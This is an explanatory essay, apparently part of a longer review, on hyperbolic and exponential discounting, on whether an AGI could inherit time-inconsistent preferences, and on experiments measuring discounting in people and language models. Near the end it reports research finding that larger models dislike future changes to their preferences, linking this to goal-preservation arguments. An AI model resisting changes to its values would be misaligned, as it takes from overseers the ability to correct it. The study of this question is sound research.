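The idea had also come up on LessWrong, where PhilGoetz's post *Is your time-discounting function a value, or a value parameter?*, from about 2011, led to a discussion of whether non-exponential discounting is simply an error. One commenter proposed discounting by absolute time instead of time relative to "now", adding that humans don't work this way but that a programmer could build it into an AI. Another doubted that this would prevent reversals. The reply was that an event's weight changes from day to day if it depends on the time remaining, but not if it depends on the date.

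abramdemski (2012), in *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, described almost exactly the repair that Miller and Yampolskiy later put into a formula. A hyperbolic discounter that could modify itself perfectly, he wrote, would fix its hyperbola to one point in time, and its discounting would flatten out over the rest of its life. He suggested that people might also resolve the conflict in the opposite way, by accepting that they will always discount steeply and settling on a constant rate. Miller and Yampolskiy's contribution is therefore less the repair itself than their account of why an AGI might not carry it out.

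### What exponential discounting requires besides consistency

Date-based weights can be consistent without being exponential, so the coherence argument needs another premise. Callender identifies this premise using three conditions that the economist Yoram Halevy defined in 2015. The conditions concern how an agent's choices in different situations are related. Four agents' choices between 16 and 30 show how the conditions differ.

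| Agent | Monday: 16 on Monday or 30 on Tuesday | Monday: 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday | Tuesday: 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1+t) | Takes the 16 | Waits | Takes the 16 |
| Hyperbolic, rewritten on Monday | Takes the 16 | Waits | Waits |
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday | Waits | Waits | Takes the 16 |

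Stationarity requires the agent to make the same choice in the first two situations, where it decides on the same day but both rewards come a day later in the second. Time invariance requires the same choice in the first and last situations, where the decision and both rewards all shift a day later. Time consistency requires the same choice in the last two situations, where only the day of the decision changes. The full conditions cover all rewards and dates.

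Halevy showed that any two of these conditions imply the third. As the table shows, if two of the pairs match, all three choices are the same, so an agent can never violate just one condition. The hyperbolic discounter violates stationarity and consistency, while its rewritten version violates stationarity and time invariance.

Callender concludes that violating stationarity doesn't by itself expose anyone to exploitation. Suppose a person prefers $100 now to $120 in a week, but would rather have $120 in a year and a week than $100 in a year. These preferences violate stationarity, but the person holds both today, so no preference has reversed. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* makes the same point and adds that the person can't be exploited if, when the year is up, they still prefer to wait the extra week for $120.

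Consistency requires exponential discounting only if one also assumes time invariance, and it isn't obvious that rationality requires time invariance. The best argument Callender can find for it is that position in time alone gives no reason to care more or less about something, a view he traces to the philosophers Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls. He rejects the argument, partly because he doubts that one can separate the passage of time from everything that changes with it, such as a person's age.

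The principle, applied strictly, would also rule out exponential discounting with δ below 1, because an agent that cares less about tomorrow than today is responding to a position in time. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* points out that "location in time" can mean either distance from the present or a calendar date. Neutrality about calendar dates is enough for time invariance, and it still lets an agent discount by distance from the present.

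Ahmed considers weights with the same ratios as Miller and Yampolskiy's rewritten function. He accepts that no one could exploit an agent that used them, but finds them unsatisfactory because he sees no reason why an agent's age should affect how much it cares about its future. An AGI that had rewritten itself could explain its weights by saying that an earlier self chose the special date, but this would not give the later self a reason of its own to treat that date as special.

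### Combining different discount rates

Ahmed mainly targets the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that people can rationally care less about their distant future because fewer psychological connections, such as memories and character traits, link them to it. Ahmed replies that these connections fade at different rates. Suppose a person loses half of their remaining memory connections and a fifth of their remaining character traits each day, and gives both equal weight. They value a reward two days away at 68 per cent of the same reward tomorrow, but a reward three days away at 72 per cent of one two days away. Memories fade faster, so the later weights depend more on character traits. If the person applies the same weights afresh each day, their preferences can reverse.

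As Ahmed notes, the same thing happens to a mind that averages a patient system and an impatient one. This strengthens Miller and Yampolskiy's suggestion that an AGI might become inconsistent by combining human preferences. They attribute the risk to people's own inconsistency, but an AGI that averaged the discount functions of consistent people would also be inconsistent if those people had different values of δ and it applied the same average every day.

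An average of different rates doesn't cause reversals if the more patient rates gain influence at the right speed. Learning from evidence can bring this about. Suppose an agent cares equally about all times but faces a constant risk of destruction, at a rate λ that it doesn't know. For a given λ, it survives until time t with probability e^(−λt). Suppose its initial beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that their density is e^(−λ). The weight it gives to a reward at time t is its overall chance of surviving to receive it:

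∫ e^(−λ) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1+t),

where the integral runs over all values of λ from zero to infinity. The agent therefore starts with exactly the hyperbolic weights from Miller and Yampolskiy's example.

Once it has survived for m periods, high values of λ look less likely. The density of its beliefs becomes (1+m)e^(−λ(1+m)), and its average estimate of the risk falls from 1 to 1/(1+m). Its weight on a reward t periods away is now

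∫ (1+m)e^(−λ(1+m)) e^(−λt) dλ = (1+m)/(1+m+t).

The factor 1+m in the numerator is the same for every reward, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The remaining part is Miller and Yampolskiy's rewritten discount function, although this agent has only updated its beliefs. On Tuesday the agent values the reward of 16 at 16 and the reward of 30 at 20, so it waits, as it planned on Monday.

Miller and Yampolskiy refer readers to a 1998 article by Sozou for conditions under which hyperbolic discounting can arise in humans. According to Ahmed, Sozou correctly derived hyperbolic weights from this model of an unknown risk but was wrong to conclude that the agent would reverse its preferences, since its estimate of the risk falls as it survives. The article therefore explains why a rational agent might start with hyperbolic weights, but gives no reason to expect the agent to be inconsistent. The agent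 would reverse its preferences if it returned to its original estimate every morning, but that would be a mistake in reasoning about evidence.

An observer could still mistake a consistent agent of this type for an inconsistent one. Suppose the risk comes from whoever promises the reward, and on Tuesday a stranger offers the agent 16 immediately or 30 the next day. The agent has no evidence about the stranger's reliability, so it values the 30 at 15 and takes the 16, without abandoning any earlier plan.

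### Trading money and planning consumption

When the rewards are money, free borrowing and lending at a steady interest rate prevents the reversal. Competition between traders also limits exploitation. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) shows that competitive markets protect many consumers whom a monopolist could exploit, even if those consumers have mistaken beliefs about their own future behaviour. In the trap that left the agent with 58 on each day, the trader used two different prices. On Monday it gave 1.65 Wednesday units for each Tuesday unit, and on Tuesday it charged about 1.94 Wednesday units for each Tuesday unit. A rival could offer better terms and still make a profit, so competition would push the two prices together. At a single price, every trade exchanges things of equal market value, so the agent can't end up with less on both days.

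In *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the work, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that when trading is costly, sure losses are plausible only for agents with inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. An AGI that accurately predicted its own behaviour would be safe from such losses in that market, but not necessarily when dealing with a single powerful trader.

Neither borrowing nor competition determines how the agent will spread its consumption over time. Suppose it has 30 units to divide between Tuesday and Wednesday and can move them between days without paying interest. Its satisfaction each day grows with the logarithm of its consumption, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. It does best to divide the 30 units in proportion to the weights it gives the two days. On Monday these are 1/2 and 1/3, so it plans to consume 18 on Tuesday and 12 on Wednesday. On Tuesday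 the weights are 1 and 1/2, so it consumes 20 and leaves 10 for Wednesday.

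## Discounting measured in people and language models

Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AGI could inherit time-inconsistent preferences from people, but they say only that "many of our preferences" are time-inconsistent. How much inconsistency an AGI could inherit depends on how often people reverse a choice as its date approaches, which few experiments have measured directly.

### Asking the same people twice

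In most experiments on discounting, each person answers questions on only one occasion. In 1995 Keren and Roelofsma offered people a smaller sum or a larger one four weeks later. When the smaller sum was available immediately, 82 per cent chose it, but when it was 26 weeks away, only 37 per cent did. These answers violate stationarity, but nobody had changed their mind.

Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012), in *Four days later in Cincinnati*, instead gave the same people the same choices again as the dates came closer. In their first experiment, 128 people answered by email on four consecutive Tuesdays, choosing between sums such as £22 and £23 due a week apart. For each of three pairs, the researchers compared each person's answer on the first Tuesday with their answer once the smaller sum was available within a day. People changed their minds in 86 of the 384 comparisons, 44 times towards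 the smaller, earlier sum and 42 times towards the larger, later one. On the first Tuesday, 47 per cent chose an immediate £20 over £21 in a week, but only 38 or 39 per cent chose the smaller sum when both sums were further off. The group violated stationarity slightly but did not drift towards the earlier reward as it approached.

In the second experiment, 201 Americans chose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 one in five weeks. Three weeks later, the researchers unexpectedly let everyone choose again, with the $20 certificate now available within the hour. Nineteen people switched to the $20 certificate and twenty switched to the $21 one.

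Three earlier studies found strong tendencies in one direction or the other. Ainslie and Haendel tested patients in a substance abuse programme, Sayman and Öncüler tested business students, and Read and van Leeuwen offered people a choice of fruit or junk food a week ahead and again when it was time to eat.

| Study | Choice | Switches to the earlier or more tempting option | Switches the other way |
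|---|---|---|---|
| Read and colleagues, first experiment | £1 more for waiting a week | 44 | 42 |
| Read and colleagues, second experiment | $1 more for waiting two weeks | 19 | 20 |
| Ainslie and Haendel | 25 per cent more for waiting three days | 26 | 4 |
| Sayman and Öncüler | A larger, later sum of money | 29 | 66 |
| Read and van Leeuwen | Fruit or junk food | 70 | 5 |

Read and colleagues suspect the patients and the business students influenced one another, since both groups were in daily contact. They think the snack results reflect the appetite aroused by food within reach, which is different from discounting by time. Some of their own participants switched because their circumstances had changed, including one woman who switched to the immediate certificate after realising her husband's birthday was coming up.

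Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) looked at individuals instead of group totals. First-year economics students in British Columbia chose between $100 and various amounts from $99 to $110 a week later. They chose once with the $100 due immediately and once with it due in four weeks. Four weeks later they faced the second choice again, now that the $100 was immediate. They also made the same choices at a tenth of the stakes. Halevy analysed 117 students, and another 59 in a version with a five-week gap, where the students didn't know the choice would come up again.

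More than half of the students were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of these made stationary choices. Of the students who were inconsistent, about half had made stationary choices. If exactly half were consistent, 200 such students would divide like this:

| Choices on the first day | Consistent later | Inconsistent later |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 75 | 50 |
| Not stationary | 25 | 50 |

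Two-thirds of the students who violated stationarity were time-inconsistent, but so were two-fifths of those who satisfied it. A person's discount curve on one day is therefore a weak guide to whether they will reverse a choice. Halevy suggests that some students saw future payments as less certain than immediate ones, and that others had not foreseen how much cash they would need. An AGI that copied only people's discount curves would miss these causes and the appetites that led people to switch to junk food.

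### Discount curves from language models

Engineers can also build hyperbolic discounting into a machine. Miller and Yampolskiy cite a 2019 paper by William Fedus and colleagues on a reinforcement learning agent (one that learns from rewards) that discounts this way. Because its discounting is built in, such an agent cannot show what a system would pick up from people. Language models are better evidence of that, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing and their developers do not normally specify a discount function.

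Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had language models choose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum at which a model was equally likely to choose either option. If that sum is $2,000 for a delay of a year, the model gives a reward a year away a weight of 1/2. They fitted an exponential and a hyperbolic curve to these weights.

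The hyperbolic curve closely matched the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while the exponential curve fitted them poorly. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, tended to fit the hyperbolic curve better and the exponential curve worse. The models ranged from small open ones with half a billion parameters to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1. This trend comes from the main analysis, which excludes models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve.

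Mazeika and colleagues conclude from the hyperbolic shape that larger models place considerable weight on the future. But the shape of a curve doesn't determine how patient a model is. A hyperbolic discounter with weights of 1/(1+t), where t is in months, gives a reward five years away about 1.6 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, while an exponential discounter with δ = 0.99 a month gives it about 55 per cent. A hyperbolic curve need not mean preference reversals either, because an unknown risk of non-payment can also produce that shape.

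Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found much less order in versions of the open models Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. They offered sums between $6 and $85 with waits of up to 180 days. Most of the models did not show the expected pattern of requiring a larger premium for a longer wait. Qwen3-4B accepted smaller premiums for longer waits even when it reasoned before answering. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern most clearly. Reasoning made the models' other choices fit the standard axioms of rational choice better, but the disorder in their choices over time remained.

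This experiment can't distinguish hyperbolic from exponential discounting, because the fitted formula makes the required premium rise linearly with the wait. If a model is indifferent when the premium is c + kd for a wait of d days, the later reward has a weight of 1/(1 + c + kd), which is a hyperbolic curve. Any model with orderly discounting would therefore have appeared hyperbolic.

### Patient answers that do not hold still

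In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money now and more money later. The score is k, where money t days away is weighted by 1/(1+kt). People in a comparison group had a k of about 0.013, which makes $100 in 30 days worth about $72 today. Qwen3-4B had a k of 0.0025, which makes it worth about $93. Qwen3-8B, a Gemini model and a Claude model discounted even less, with a k of 0.0016.

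The researchers then raised or lowered the later reward in each question until the model changed its answer. For Qwen3-4B, this gave an average k of 0.076, about 30 times the questionnaire's estimate, and values as high as 0.657. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning first, it often chose the immediate reward over every later sum offered. For example, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, writing that immediate money is useful. That choice implies a k above 2.7, more than a thousand times the questionnaire's estimate.

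Heroin patients discounted about twice as steeply as the comparison group. But when Qwen3-8B played such a patient and reasoned aloud in the same study, it chose to wait in 22 of the 27 questions, and once chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately. It mentioned recovery and self-control in its reasoning. The model seems to have reproduced how people write about overcoming addiction rather than how patients choose.

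A separate test offered 30 models, including newer ones, a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum would arrive in time. With such a deadline, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the smaller sum essentially every time. The small Qwen model that the study focused on chose it about half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option was listed first.

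With no deadline, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 usually preferred the larger sum, whichever option was listed first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the larger sum 94 per cent of the time when it was listed second and 17 per cent when it was listed first. The test did not estimate discount curves, so it does not show whether these models discount hyperbolically. Their developers have since released stronger models.

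Rios-Sialer and colleagues also examined the small Qwen model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. A simple classifier could tell short-term from long-term preferences with 99 per cent accuracy. The activations represented time horizons in order, from seconds to centuries, but just before the reply began, this graded information collapsed into a signal for one option or the other. The researchers then added a fixed vector to the activations in one layer, which multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. People can therefore change a model's patience without finding a utility function to edit. But Miller and Yampolskiy's rewrite fixes the discount weights to dates, which a general push towards later rewards would not do.

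### Waiting for a second marshmallow

An experiment in which a model decides again every minute looks closer to a test of reversals. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one treat now or wait for two. In 19,200 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, eating earned 1 point and waiting a simulated 20 minutes earned 2. The model ate at the first opportunity in 12.5 per cent of runs and later in another 11.6 per cent.

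The later group changed their minds, but hyperbolic discounting doesn't explain why. The single marshmallow is always available immediately, while the wait for two gets shorter every minute. An agent that discounts by delay, whether exponentially or hyperbolically, finds waiting more attractive as time goes on, so if it was willing to wait 20 minutes at the start, it should still be willing when ten remain.

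The roles the researchers assigned had a much stronger influence. After adjusting for the other conditions, the odds of eating in any given minute were about 66 times as high for a model playing a child as for one playing an adult. When the researchers removed both the ages and the instructions about craving sweets, nearly every run lasted to the end.

### How to test for a reversal

A language model with fixed weights should answer the same prompt the same way on any date, apart from random variation. If the prompt gives only delays, such as "now" and "in a month", the model therefore satisfies time invariance. Invariance and consistency together imply stationarity, which hyperbolic discounting violates, so a stable hyperbolic curve would mean that the model reverses some of its choices. This inference is weaker if the answers are noisy, or if the model can see a record of its earlier plan,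 because the later prompt is then different.

A direct test would offer the same two dated rewards and change only the prompt's date. For example, a prompt dated 1 March could offer $1,000 on 1 June or $1,070 on 1 July, and a fresh prompt dated 1 June could offer the same choice. With weights of 1/(1+kt) and the questionnaire's k of 0.0025 for Qwen3-4B, a model would choose the $1,070 in March and the $1,000 in June. This reversal happens only if the later reward is between about $1,061 and $1,075. With the human k of 0.013, the range is about $1,178 to $1,390. The range is much narrower for patient hyperbolic discounters, so a test would need closely spaced amounts to detect their reversals.

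The test would also have to swap the order of the options, repeat each question and count changes in both directions, as Read and colleagues did with people. A model that chose the later reward 80 per cent of the time regardless of the date would give different answers in 32 per cent of pairs, with half of the changes towards the earlier reward and half away from it. Only an excess of changes towards the earlier reward would point to hyperbolic discounting.

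None of the four language-model studies changes only the stated date in this way.

### Whether models mind a change of preference

Even if a model did reverse its choices, it would need a reason to prevent this before it would rewrite or bind its later self. In a related experiment, Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes that a model had already ranked, such as receiving a kayak and a fall in global poverty, and measured how much the model valued a future in which its ranking of the two had flipped. Larger models tended to have a stronger dislike of flips between outcomes that they currently valued very differently.

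This fits Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals, but the researchers caution that their results do not show present-day models actively resisting changes to their values. Their questions also did not state what caused the flips. A model might object to developers changing its values and still not care that its choice between two payments will change as the payments get closer.

Before the model makes its first choice, an experimenter could learn more by offering to make that choice binding for a small fee. A model that expected no new information would have a reason to pay only if it were a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter. None of the four studies makes this offer, so they don't measure a model's willingness to pay to bind its later self.
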